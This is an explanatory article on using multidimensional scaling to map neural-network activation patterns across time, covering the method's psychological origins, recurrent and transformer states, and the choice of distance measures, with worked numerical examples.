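# Multidimensional scaling of neural-network activation patterns: comparing a network's states across time

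## Background: activation patterns, time and the origins of scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of statistical methods that turn a table of dissimilarities into a map. The table holds one number for every pair of items, larger the more the two differ, and the method places a point for each item so that the distances on the map match those numbers as closely as possible. Psychologists developed it between the 1930s and the 1960s to study how people perceive colours, sounds and other stimuli. Artificial neural network researchers later adopted it to compare a network's activity at different moments. Each moment becomes a point, and a line through the points in time order shows, for instance, whether the activity drifted steadily or kept returning to earlier patterns.

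### Units, weights and two kinds of network

An artificial neural network consists of many units, each of which holds a single number, its activation, at any given moment. Units are arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the data as numbers, an output layer holds the result, and the layers between them are called "hidden" because they have no direct contact with the outside. Every connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the first unit's activation raises or lowers the second's. In the simplest networks, a unit's activation is calculated by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding the results, and squeezing the total into a fixed range.

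A network's weights usually begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process with more examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Scaling compares activation patterns, each of which lists the activations of a chosen set of units at one moment. Researchers treat the pattern as a record of the network's state, meaning what the network is doing at that moment, but the record omits any units outside the chosen set.

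A network without loops gives the same output for the same input, whatever came before, which makes it poorly suited to language. In *Finding Structure in Time*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1990) addressed this by adding a loop. At every step, the program copies the hidden layer's activations into a spare set of units, and at the next step those copies feed into the hidden layer together with the new input. A network with such a loop is called a recurrent network. Its hidden pattern depends on the present input and on the previous pattern, which depended on the one before it, and so on back to the start. Elman noted that this trace of the past need not be a literal record, because training shapes it to the task.

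The obvious alternative was to present the whole sequence at once, with its elements side by side across the input layer. Elman objected that this limits the sequence's length and, worse, loses the similarity between patterns that differ only in timing. The sequences 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same pattern shifted by two steps, but their ones overlap in only one position. A network that receives the whole sequence at once has to learn from examples that the two are related.

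Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, partly return to the arrangement that Elman rejected. A transformer takes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the whole row available. At each layer, an operation called attention computes how much every earlier token matters to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. The same weights apply at every position, so the network does not have to relearn a phrase for each position where it might occur, but the length of the row is still limited.

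A recurrent network of Elman's kind overwrites its hidden layer at each step, so a single activation pattern contains everything it carries forward from the past. A transformer keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens and uses them again. Its pattern at the latest token can therefore omit much of the information still available to the network, so comparing these patterns alone is a less complete comparison of the network's states.

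### Why single units tell so little

One of Elman's networks, with only two hidden units, predicted the next digit in a string of ones and zeros. He could name what each unit did. One became highly active when the digits were all alike, and the other when they alternated. Units in larger networks seldom have roles that are so easy to name. Suppose that unit 17, in a hidden layer of eighty, has an activation of 0.8 for a sentence about dogs. It may well have the same activation for a sentence about tax returns, and 0.1 for one about wolves. The network represents dogs by a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for many other things. This is called a distributed representation. Because unit 17 takes part in so many patterns, the things it responds to have no common name.

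The philosopher Dan Lloyd used scaling to look for traces of past and future in a network's present state. His *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* describes comparing whole patterns by the distance between them instead of interpreting units one at a time. He also considers a layer in which each unit has one job and is on only when the network does that job. Every pattern then differs from every other by the same amount, so a map of them would show no real groups. The map would also be unnecessary, because each active unit would identify the job. When jobs share units, some pairs of patterns overlap more than others, and a map can show these differences. Scaling is therefore most useful in layers where units can't be interpreted one at a time.

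### Which moments?

"Across time" can mean several things, and maps that look alike can rest on quite different comparisons. The narrowest comparison stays within one run of a network. The weights stay fixed while the network processes a sequence, and the researcher records a pattern at every step, so any difference between two patterns comes from the input or from what the network has carried over. In a language model, the steps are tokens. Someone studying a long conversation may prefer one pattern per turn, but then has to decide whether to use the last token's pattern or an average over all the tokens in the turn, and this choice can change the map.

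During training, by contrast, the weights themselves change. Developers save copies of a network at intervals, and a researcher can give the same inputs to an early copy and a late one. The inputs must be the same because otherwise a difference between two patterns could come from either the weights or the inputs.

Many researchers also treat depth, the passage of one input through successive layers, as a time axis. This is reasonable because the layers compute in a fixed order. But unit 17 of the third layer and unit 17 of the ninth are different units with different weights, so a researcher who uses a distance that pairs them has to justify the correspondence. This problem does not arise within a single run of a recurrent network, because the units are the same at every step.

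### From judgements of similarity to maps

Psychologists, by contrast, started with similarities and had no coordinates. Most people will agree that orange looks more like red than like green, without having to name the dimensions along which colours differ. Older methods of measuring sensation required the experimenter to know those dimensions beforehand and study them one at a time. Warren Torgerson pointed out in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects* (1950) that often nobody knew what the dimensions were, or even how many there were.

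The idea that a map can be recovered from a table of distances is much older. In 1635 the Dutch cartographer Jacob van Langren published a map of County Durham with a small table of the distances between its towns. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, count this as a predecessor of the method. Van Langren already had the map, whereas scaling constructs one from the distances alone.

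Multidimensional scaling in psychology is usually dated to 1938. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* credits Marion Richardson, who applied scaling to judgements of colours, and Gale Young and Alston Householder, who worked out how to recover positions from distances. Roger Shepard, a later pioneer quoted in Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, traced the idea of similarity as nearness back to Isaac Newton. By his account, little came of the idea until a group of psychologists, first at Chicago and then at Princeton, arrived at a fully workable method with Torgerson's 1952 paper.

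Torgerson's *Multidimensional scaling* (1952) divides the method into three steps. First, people judge stimuli in threes, deciding, for example, which of two colours is more like a third, and the researcher uses many such judgements to compute a comparative distance for every pair. Judgements of "more alike" and "less alike" have no natural zero, so these distances are all off by the same unknown amount, which the researcher estimates and corrects for in the second step. The third step is to find how many dimensions are needed to represent the distances and where each stimulus falls along them.

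Torgerson had already tested the method on colours, where he could check the answer. The Munsell system is a standard scheme that orders colours along scales. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling* (Torgerson, 1951) reports experiments in which the two dimensions obtained from people's judgements agreed very well with the Munsell scales. This is good evidence that the method can recover dimensions when they exist. Researchers who apply scaling to a hidden layer can seldom run the same check, because there is usually no known correct map of a trained network to compare the result with.

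Torgerson's method used the numerical values of the distances, and psychologists doubted that people's ratings were that precise. Someone who rates one pair of sounds at 8 for dissimilarity and another at 4 has put the pairs in order, but the first pair may not be twice as dissimilar. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a computer program that needs only the order. It moves the points until the most similar pairs are closest together, the next most similar are a little farther apart, and so on, and it looks for the smallest number of dimensions in which this nearly succeeds. A ranking can determine the map because there are many more pairs than points. With 36 points there are 630 pairs, and ranking their distances leaves the points very little room to move on a flat sheet.

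Shepard was working at Bell Telephone Laboratories when his program first settled on a stable arrangement, at 2.33 p.m. on 17 March 1961 according to the computer's log. In two papers of 1964, as Meulman recounts, his colleague Joseph Kruskal defined a single number, called stress, for how badly the distances on the map match the data, and gave a procedure that moves the points to lower it. According to Davison, psychologists began to use scaling frequently only after this work.

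In a classic example from those years, Ernst Rothkopf had 598 people who knew no Morse code listen to pairs of signals and judge whether the two were the same. On the map that Groenen and Borg draw from his table of confusions, one direction runs from short signals to long ones, and another follows the mix of dots and dashes, even though the program had no information about either property. No such map can show the effect of presentation order. People confused B with D at a rate of 31 per cent in one order and 62 per cent in the other, but a distance is the same in both directions, so the analyst must combine the two rates into one before scaling.

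The pioneers of scaling disagreed about how to read the map it produced. Kruskal, like most users then, wanted to know what the dimensions meant. Louis Guttman, who devised a rival program, regarded the axes only as an aid to constructing the map, and looked for regions and neighbourhoods that made sense given what he knew of the objects. Many psychologists went further and took the map as a model of how the mind judges similarity. Groenen and Borg consider that line of research finished. Scaling survived as a general tool that can be applied to any table of dissimilarities, whatever their source.

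### The method reaches neural networks

By around 1990, connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units instead of rules and symbols, had tables of data that they could analyse with multidimensional scaling (MDS). They could not interpret their networks' hidden layers unit by unit, so they turned to multivariate statistics, which analyses many measurements at once. *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* presents MDS as one of several such techniques for reducing a layer of eighty units to something a person can look at.

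Borrowing scaling from psychology to study networks changed what a map is evidence for. Davison separates direct similarities, which people report, from derived ones, which a researcher calculates from other measurements. Distances between activation patterns are derived. Psychologists hoped to uncover dimensions that nobody could observe, whereas a connectionist can print out all eighty activations, so scaling adds no information about the layer and only makes some of it visible. Derived distances are also harder to interpret. If people call two colours alike, the similarity is real at least for them, but a short distance between two activation patterns does not show whether their closeness affects what the network does next.

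Distances also have no direction, so a table of them does not record which state came first. The researcher has to add the order back at the end.

Researchers record the activations of the same units at each moment of interest and measure the distance between every pair of recorded patterns. They then use multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a map in two or three dimensions, and join the points in the order in which the states occurred.

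## Each unit as a dimension: turning a pattern into a point

If a layer has only two units, we can plot its activation patterns on a sheet of paper, with the first unit's activation along the bottom and the second's up the side. Every pattern the layer can produce is then a point on the sheet. For example, activations of 0.8 and 0.6 give the point 0.8 across and 0.6 up. A third unit adds an axis at right angles to the other two, so each pattern becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Nobody can picture a fourth axis at right angles to those three, but four numbers still fix a point in four dimensions, just as two fix a point on paper.

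*Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* uses a hidden layer with eighty units as its example. Each pattern the layer can produce is a point in the layer's activation space, which has eighty dimensions, and the eighty activations are the point's coordinates. A researcher can therefore measure the distance between any two patterns.

### The state table

Recording n units at T moments produces a table with T rows and n columns. Each row is the activation pattern at one moment, and therefore one point. These tables can be large. Elman, for example, saved the pattern of 150 hidden units after every word in a stream of more than 27,000 words.

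An invented example network has eight units and is recorded at five moments. At moment t, units t to t + 3 are on (activation 1) and the rest are off (0).

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
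| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones look like a block sliding to the right only because someone numbered the units in that order. Shuffling the columns breaks up the block but doesn't change the distances between the five points. Moments 1 and 2 are close together because units 2, 3 and 4 are on in both. Moments 1 and 5 are far apart because they share no active units, even though the fifth row, like the second, is a shifted copy of the first. Elman raised this difficulty about patterns that differ only in timing.

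### What goes into a row

The "state" in a state table is whatever the researcher chose to record. Elman's networks had one hidden layer, which left little choice. Deep networks have many layers, each with its own activation space, and in a transformer even "layer 12" is ambiguous. For every token, a transformer passes a list of numbers through its layers, and each layer adds its own values to those numbers. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer a residual vector. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for a single layer that contain three versions of this vector, one as it arrives, one after attention has added its part, and one after a small ordinary network, applied to each token separately, has added another. A map could use any of these, or the activations inside the small network.

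Entries in residual vectors from different layers aren't necessarily comparable, even though the vectors have the same length and would fit in one table. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites direct measurements in which the vector's coordinate frame rotates from one layer to the next.

The researcher must also choose between values before and after the nonlinearity, the function that maps a unit's total input into a fixed range. A common S-shaped function turns totals of 5 and 10 into 0.993 and 0.99995, and totals of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73. The first pair starts five times as far apart as the second, but after the function is applied, the second pair is more than thirty times as far apart as the first. Later layers receive only the values after the nonlinearity, so those are the better choice for studying what information the rest of the network can use.

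Transformers involve a similar choice. In many current models, normalisation divides a residual vector by its overall size before attention uses it, so two vectors that differ only in size become the same point.

A transformer also has separate activations at each token position. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) draws these activations as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers up the other. A row can be used as a table of one layer's states through the text, and a column as a table of one token's states through the layers.

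Some researchers average several patterns into one row, which may then match no pattern the network actually produced. Elman did this for one analysis, reducing thousands of patterns to 29, one for each word in the vocabulary. Tony Plate warned him that this was risky because a hidden pattern depends heavily on the preceding words. Words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore checked the averages against the individual patterns.

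### Centring and rescaling

Centring subtracts each unit's average over all the recorded moments. Unit 1 in the example is on at one moment out of five, so its average is 0.2 and its column becomes 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2. Every point moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the straight-line distances between them don't change.

That holds only if every row has the same amount subtracted. *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* describes this problem in PET, a brain-imaging technique whose published patterns are usually differences between a task and a control condition. If two studies of reading aloud used different controls, such as reciting the alphabet and reading silently, their patterns would differ even if brain activity during reading aloud was much the same. Lloyd therefore restricted his survey to 36 experiments with the same control, resting with the eyes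 closed.

Rescaling does change distances. The analyst usually divides each centred column by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that unit varies, so that all units vary equally. *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, a study of neurons in monkeys, uses responses rescaled this way. In the eight-unit example, the standard deviation is 0.40 for units 1 and 5 and 0.49 for units 2 and 6. Between moments 1 and 2, unit 1 goes off and unit 5 comes on. Between moments 2 and 3, units 2 and 6 do the same. These two steps are equally long in the raw table, but after rescaling the first is longer, because the columns for units 1 and 5 are divided by a smaller number.

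Rescaling is most attractive when a few units have far larger values than the rest, as happens in language models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) plots such outliers in the tenth layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B. These units will dominate the distances if their values vary from token to token, but they cancel out if their values are constant. But rescaling also magnifies units that barely vary, whose small fluctuations may not matter.

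Neither version measures how much a unit affects the output. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria studied a network with 300 hidden units that converts written words into sounds, and objected that multidimensional scaling leaves out the output weights. A unit with almost no influence on the output can therefore move a point as far as a unit that determines it.

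People who record real neurons have further choices to make. *Local field potentials reflect cortical population dynamics* leaves out neurons that fire less than once a second on average, takes square roots of the spike counts and smooths them over time. Smoothing mixes neighbouring moments into each row, so successive points tend to lie close together whatever the neurons were doing.

### What one point leaves out

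In Elman's simple recurrent network, the hidden pattern is a complete state, because nothing else carries over from one step to the next. If the weights are fixed and the network is at the same point at two different moments, the same subsequent inputs will produce the same future states. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained such a network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Its hidden patterns contained information about the whole path through the grammar, to the extent that this information helped with prediction.

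Other recurrent networks need more columns. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps a second set of numbers, the cell state, alongside its hidden activations. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) point out in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* that cell states, unlike the hidden activations in their networks, have no fixed range. Adding cell states to the table makes the state complete but again raises the question of how to scale the columns.

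In a transformer, the vector at one token is only part of the network's state. Each layer also computes three shorter vectors from every token's residual vector, called the query, key and value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) informally describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it has to offer, and the value as the content it contributes. Attention weights each token's value by how well its key matches the new token's query. The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

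Suppose a model reads two stories that are identical except for the name of a ship on the first page. At the word "the" on page ten, its activation vectors for the two stories may be almost the same, because the ship's name doesn't help predict the next word. When someone asks a page later what the ship was called, attention retrieves the name from page one, and the model gives a different answer for each story even though the two points on page ten were nearly the same.

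*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the cache as the model's memory and the final-layer vector as a summary of the current step. Qasim and colleagues call the cache entirely redundant in the sense that it doesn't need to be stored. A program can discard the keys and values and recompute them from the residual vectors, and six models generated the same text either way. The proof still requires the residual vectors at every position, and knowing them at one layer determines only the next token, because processing later tokens starts at the bottom layer and uses keys and values from there as well.

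Putting everything into one row doesn't work well either. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that Qasim and colleagues tested, the residual vector has 2,560 entries, while the cache holds 69,632 numbers per token. After a hundred tokens, a row would need nearly seven million columns, and the next token would add another 69,632. Points with different numbers of coordinates don't lie in the same space, so the researcher has to drop or summarise something before measuring distances.

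A single vector still contains some history, because attention adds information from earlier tokens to it, but how much it contains depends on training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training doesn't require a transformer to put everything it needs into one vector, since it can always attend to earlier tokens. They add a second task, in which a small extra network predicts the next final-layer vector from the present one and the next token. They prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, its final-layer vector is sufficient for predicting the rest of the text. A map of single-token vectors from such a model would be nearly as complete as one from Elman's network, but ordinary language models don't come with this guarantee.

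### Rotating the axes

Even a map of complete states doesn't show which unit did what. By Pythagoras, the distance between the two-unit pattern (0.8, 0.6) and the pattern in which both units are off is the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, which is 1. If we keep the points fixed and rotate the axes until the first one passes through the pattern, its coordinates become (1, 0), but the distance is still 1. A map made from the distances therefore can't show whether both units were active or only the first.

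The same is true in any number of dimensions. Let x and y be two patterns and Q a rotation, which mathematically is a matrix with QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every pattern as it is. Then

$$\|Qx-Qy\|^2=(x-y)^\top Q^\top Q\,(x-y)=(x-y)^\top(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2 .$$

Ashkboos and colleagues applied such a rotation to real language models because the outliers made it difficult to store the activations with fewer digits. They rotated the residual stream and built the reverse rotation into the weights that use it. This changed the individual entries and removed the outliers, but the output stayed the same apart from rounding. A map of the residual vectors based on straight-line distances would also stay the same. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that rotating the vectors without adjusting the weights changes what the network computes.

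The axes of the residual stream are largely a matter of convention. Models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, are an exception. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. The axes of units after a nonlinearity are also real features of the network, because the function acts on each unit separately.

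Rescaling each unit breaks the invariance to rotation, because the result depends on the directions of the axes. Rescaling the original and the rotated Llama this way would produce different maps, even though the two models give the same answers. This is a good reason not to rescale residual vectors unit by unit.

In a later study with 70 hidden units, Elman saw no guarantee that the important directions would line up with individual units. *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* calls the axes of the finished map arbitrary and treats only the relative positions of the points as meaningful.

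### Moments, units or networks

To compare the units with one another, a researcher has to transpose the table, so that each row lists one unit's activations at successive moments. In the example, unit 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and unit 4 becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The map then has eight points instead of five, and two points are close if their units were active at the same times. A researcher can easily make this map by accident. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* and *Local field potentials reflect cortical population dynamics* both arrange their recordings with one row per neuron, and a program that treats every row as a point will map the neurons. The researcher can usually catch the mistake by counting the points. A line joining these points in order would follow only the numbering of the units.

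A point can also stand for a whole network. Hintze and colleagues trained twenty copies of each of their networks, so a map of one network's copies would have twenty points. Each point would summarise an entire state table, so the researcher would first need a way to compare tables. If the points were instead copies of one network saved during training and joined in order, the line would show how the network changed as it learned, but not how its activity changes from one moment to the next.

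## Distance between points as similarity between states

To turn a state table into a distance matrix, a researcher compares every pair of rows and records one number for each pair. That number depends on the distance measure used. Lin (2022), in *Geometric and Topological Inference for Deep Representations of Complex Networks*, proposes testing several measures on recurrent networks, including Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance. Depending on the states being compared, the results from these three can range from fully consistent to contradictory.

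### Three measures

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. If x and y are activation patterns over n units, and xᵢ is the activation of unit i in pattern x, the distance is

$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lines, which run from the origin (the point where every unit is off) to x and to y:

$$d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

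It is 0 when the lines point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Correlation distance is the same calculation after subtracting from each pattern its own average activation, written x̄ or ȳ:

$$d_R(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

This subtraction runs along a row of the state table. Centring, described earlier, runs down a column, and the two have different effects.

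In the eight-unit example, the patterns at moments 1 and 2 differ only at units 1 and 5, by 1 each time, so their Euclidean distance is √2, or about 1.41. They share three active units, and each has length √4 = 2, so their cosine distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. For the correlation distance, subtracting each pattern's mean of 0.5 turns ones into 0.5 and zeros into −0.5. The patterns match at six units and differ at two, so their correlation is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and their correlation distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

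Each further step removes one more shared unit, so everything depends on the lag, the number of steps between two moments.

| Lag | Pairs of moments | Shared active units | Squared Euclidean | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2.45 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

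Squared Euclidean distance is twice the lag, cosine distance is a quarter of it and correlation distance is half of it. The full matrix of Euclidean distances has zeros on the diagonal and the same numbers above it as below:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moment 1** | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| **Moment 2** | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
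| **Moment 3** | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| **Moment 4** | 2.45 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| **Moment 5** | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 |

The measures agree here because all five patterns have the same length. Multiplying out the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns of length r gives

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y=2r^2\,d_C(x,y),$$

where x · y is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. With r² = 4, the squared Euclidean distance is always eight times the cosine distance. The correlation distance keeps in step because the patterns also have the same average.

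### Where they part

Suppose every activation at moment 3 doubles, so that units 3 to 6 have the value 2. The Euclidean distance from moment 2 to moment 3 rises from 1.41 to 2.83, the same as the distance between the first and last moments. The cosine distance stays at 0.25, because doubling a pattern changes the length of its vector but not its direction. The correlation distance doesn't change either.

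Whether this doubling should count as a change of state depends on the network. Normalisation removes the doubling in many language models, so cosine distance better reflects what their layers receive. Elman's networks have no such step, so a general rise in activity could affect what they do next.

If every unit at moment 3 rises by 1 instead, the correlation distance to moment 2 is still 0.5, while the Euclidean distance rises to 3.16 and the cosine distance falls slightly to 0.22. Correlation distance is therefore a reasonable choice for recordings whose overall level drifts for reasons unrelated to the question. It is harder to justify for residual vectors, because rotating the axes changes the average of the entries. Models with LayerNorm are again the exception, since correlation distance reflects what their layers receive, apart from a learned rescaling of each entry.

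Cosine distance depends on where the origin is. Centring the columns moves the origin to the mean of the data, which changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones. In the original example, the cosine distance is 0.25 both from moment 1 to moment 2 and from moment 2 to moment 3. After centring, the first is 0.53 and the second is 1. Moment 3 now lies close to the origin, so a small change in its position can greatly change its direction from the origin. Two researchers who both report "cosine distance" may therefore have different matrices if only one of them centred the table.

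### When a few units or states dominate

Suppose the example network has a ninth unit that alternates between 20 and 23. The difference of 3 adds 9 to a squared distance, more than the other eight units combined can add. Moments 1 and 2 are now 3.32 apart. Moments 1 and 5 are still 2.83 apart because the ninth unit has the same value at both. A map of these distances would show two groups, the odd moments and the even ones, and the steady drift would be hard to see.

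If the ninth unit stays at 20 throughout, it does not affect the Euclidean distances, but the cosine distance between the first and last moments drops from 1 to 0.01. All five patterns then point in almost the same direction, although the other eight units behave as before.

Language models have units like this, as the outliers in Llama 2 showed. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called them "rogue dimensions" in 2021. In models of that time, such as BERT and GPT-2, one to three units often dominated both cosine and Euclidean measures, but they were not the units that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Later work described "massive activations", single values far above the rest that appear only at certain tokens and make whole states outliers. If moment 1 in the example were a hundred times larger, it would lie about 200 from each of the others, and on a map 20 centimetres wide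 the other four moments would all fall within about 2.5 millimetres of one another. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found very large states at the first token of a text and warn that a few such states can hide the structure among the others.

One remedy is to scale every state to unit length, as Ning and colleagues do for some of their pictures. This brings outlying states closer to the rest but discards their size, and it does not correct for a single unit that is large in every state. To correct for that, researchers standardise each unit, dividing it by its standard deviation. In the example with the alternating ninth unit, standardising puts moments 1 and 2 at a distance of 4.08 and moments 1 and 5 at 6.45, so the drift is visible again. As described earlier, standardising also gives barely varying units more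 influence and makes the distances depend on the axes.

Whitening avoids the second cost. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, including directions that run across several units:

$$d_W(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

Rotating the axes doesn't affect this distance, but whitening can erase the differences between distances that the researcher wants to see. Five points vary in at most four independent directions, and whitening the five moments of the original example rescales all four to have equal variance. (Σ has no ordinary inverse here, so the calculation uses only those four directions.) Every pair of moments is then the same distance apart, 3.16, so the matrix no longer shows which moments are neighbours and which are the two ends of the sequence.

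Whitening makes all states equally distant in almost any table with no more moments than units, if the researcher estimates the covariance matrix Σ from that table alone. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual vector has 2,560 entries, this would erase all the structure in a thousand-token text. Researchers can avoid this by estimating Σ from a far larger body of text or by whitening only the few directions with the most variation. Even then, directions in which the states hardly differ count as much as the main ones.

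### Noise makes everything look further apart

An artificial network with fixed weights gives the same activations, apart from rounding, each time it processes the same sequence. Recordings from brains contain noise, which on average increases the measured distances between them. Random errors rarely cancel exactly, so two recordings of the same state will almost never coincide.

The size of the effect follows from the formula. If each of n units carries an independent error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the measured patterns x̂ and ŷ satisfy

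$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x-\hat y\|^2=\|x-y\|^2+2n\sigma^2,$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over many repetitions. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the eight-unit example would add 4 to every squared distance. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 would become 6, 8, 10 and 12. The first and last moments would then be only twice as far apart as neighbours, in squared distance, when the true ratio is four.

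Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher records each state twice, in sessions A and B, takes the difference between the two states in each session, and multiplies one difference by the other:

$$d_{cv}^2(x,y)=(\hat x_A-\hat y_A)\cdot(\hat x_B-\hat y_B).$$

A real difference has the same sign in both sessions, so it contributes a positive product. Errors that are independent between sessions have the same sign about as often as opposite signs, so their products average out to zero over many repetitions. Suppose a unit has the same true activation in two states, but the measured difference is 0.3 in session A and −0.2 in session B. Squaring these differences gives 0.09 and 0.04, both positive, while multiplying them together gives −0.06.

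The estimate of squared distance is right on average, but a single value can be negative, which no map can show. Setting the negative values to zero brings back some of the bias. The method also requires the same states to occur twice, which is much easier to arrange for pictures on a screen than for the tenth minute of a conversation.

Lin proposes a different way to handle unreliable short distances. Two states closer together than a lower threshold count as the same, and all pairs farther apart than an upper threshold count as equally different. The argument for the upper threshold is that randomly placed clusters in a high-dimensional space are usually easy to separate, so a network may not need the exact distances between them.

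### Near for whom?

None of these measures accounts for what the rest of the network does with the activations, which was Bullinaria's objection to scaling. A layer with two units shows how much this can matter. Suppose an output unit gives the first unit's activation a weight of 0 and the second's a weight of 20, subtracts 11 from the weighted sum, and passes the result through the usual S-shaped function.

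| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.999 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 0.9999 |

A and B are eight times as far apart as A and C. But A and B produce the same output, while the output is well below one half at A and well above it at C. A map based on Euclidean distances would place A closer to C than to B, which would mislead readers who want to know what the network will do.

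The researcher can take the weights into account by measuring distances after multiplying by them:

$$d_{out}(x,y)=\|W(x-y)\|,$$

where W is the matrix of weights from this layer to the next. The distance from A to B is then 0 and the distance from A to C is 2. But D and E are also 2 apart by this measure, and their outputs differ by less than a thousandth, because the S-shaped function is nearly flat at that point. The same gap can therefore matter in one region of activation space and be negligible in another.

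In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) suggests revising clusters of activation points according to how the next layer responds to them, a method he calls processing topography analysis. For each point in a layer's activation space, the researcher calculates how much a small movement changes the next layer's response. They draw boundaries where the change is large, adjusting the cut-off for "large" until the boundaries divide the space into about as many regions as there are clusters. The researcher can then merge clusters that lie within one region and split any cluster that straddles a boundary. Shea offered the method as an idea that still needed testing on real networks.

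Recurrent networks add a further difficulty because the hidden layer feeds its own next state as well as the output. In the example, unit 1 has no effect on the present output, but through the loop it could determine the output ten steps later. A distance weighted by the present output alone would put A and B at the same point, even if they led to different outputs later. So any weighted distance is relative to a particular set of later calculations. Testing whether the network depends on a difference requires changing the state and observing the result.

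### Nearness as sameness of meaning

From 1989 onwards, Paul Churchland made a stronger claim, which philosophers have argued over, that closeness between two patterns in activation space is similarity in what they mean. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that fit this view: people largely agree about which things are alike, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

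Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, retells Churchland's example of a network that recognised faces. Its hidden-layer activation patterns for faces lay in one region and those for other scenes in another. The face region was divided into male and female parts. Churchland took the average pattern in each part as its prototype and interpreted a point halfway between the male and female prototypes as a face of ambiguous gender.

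In the early version of Churchland's theory, each axis of the space stood for a property, and a pattern's content was its position along the axes. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two minds. Two people could share a thought only if their spaces had the same axes, and checking that would mean deciding whether an axis in one brain stood for the same property as an axis in the other. That is the problem of sameness of meaning, which the theory was meant to solve. They also argued that if each state gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, then a difference anywhere changes every meaning, and communication becomes impossible to explain.

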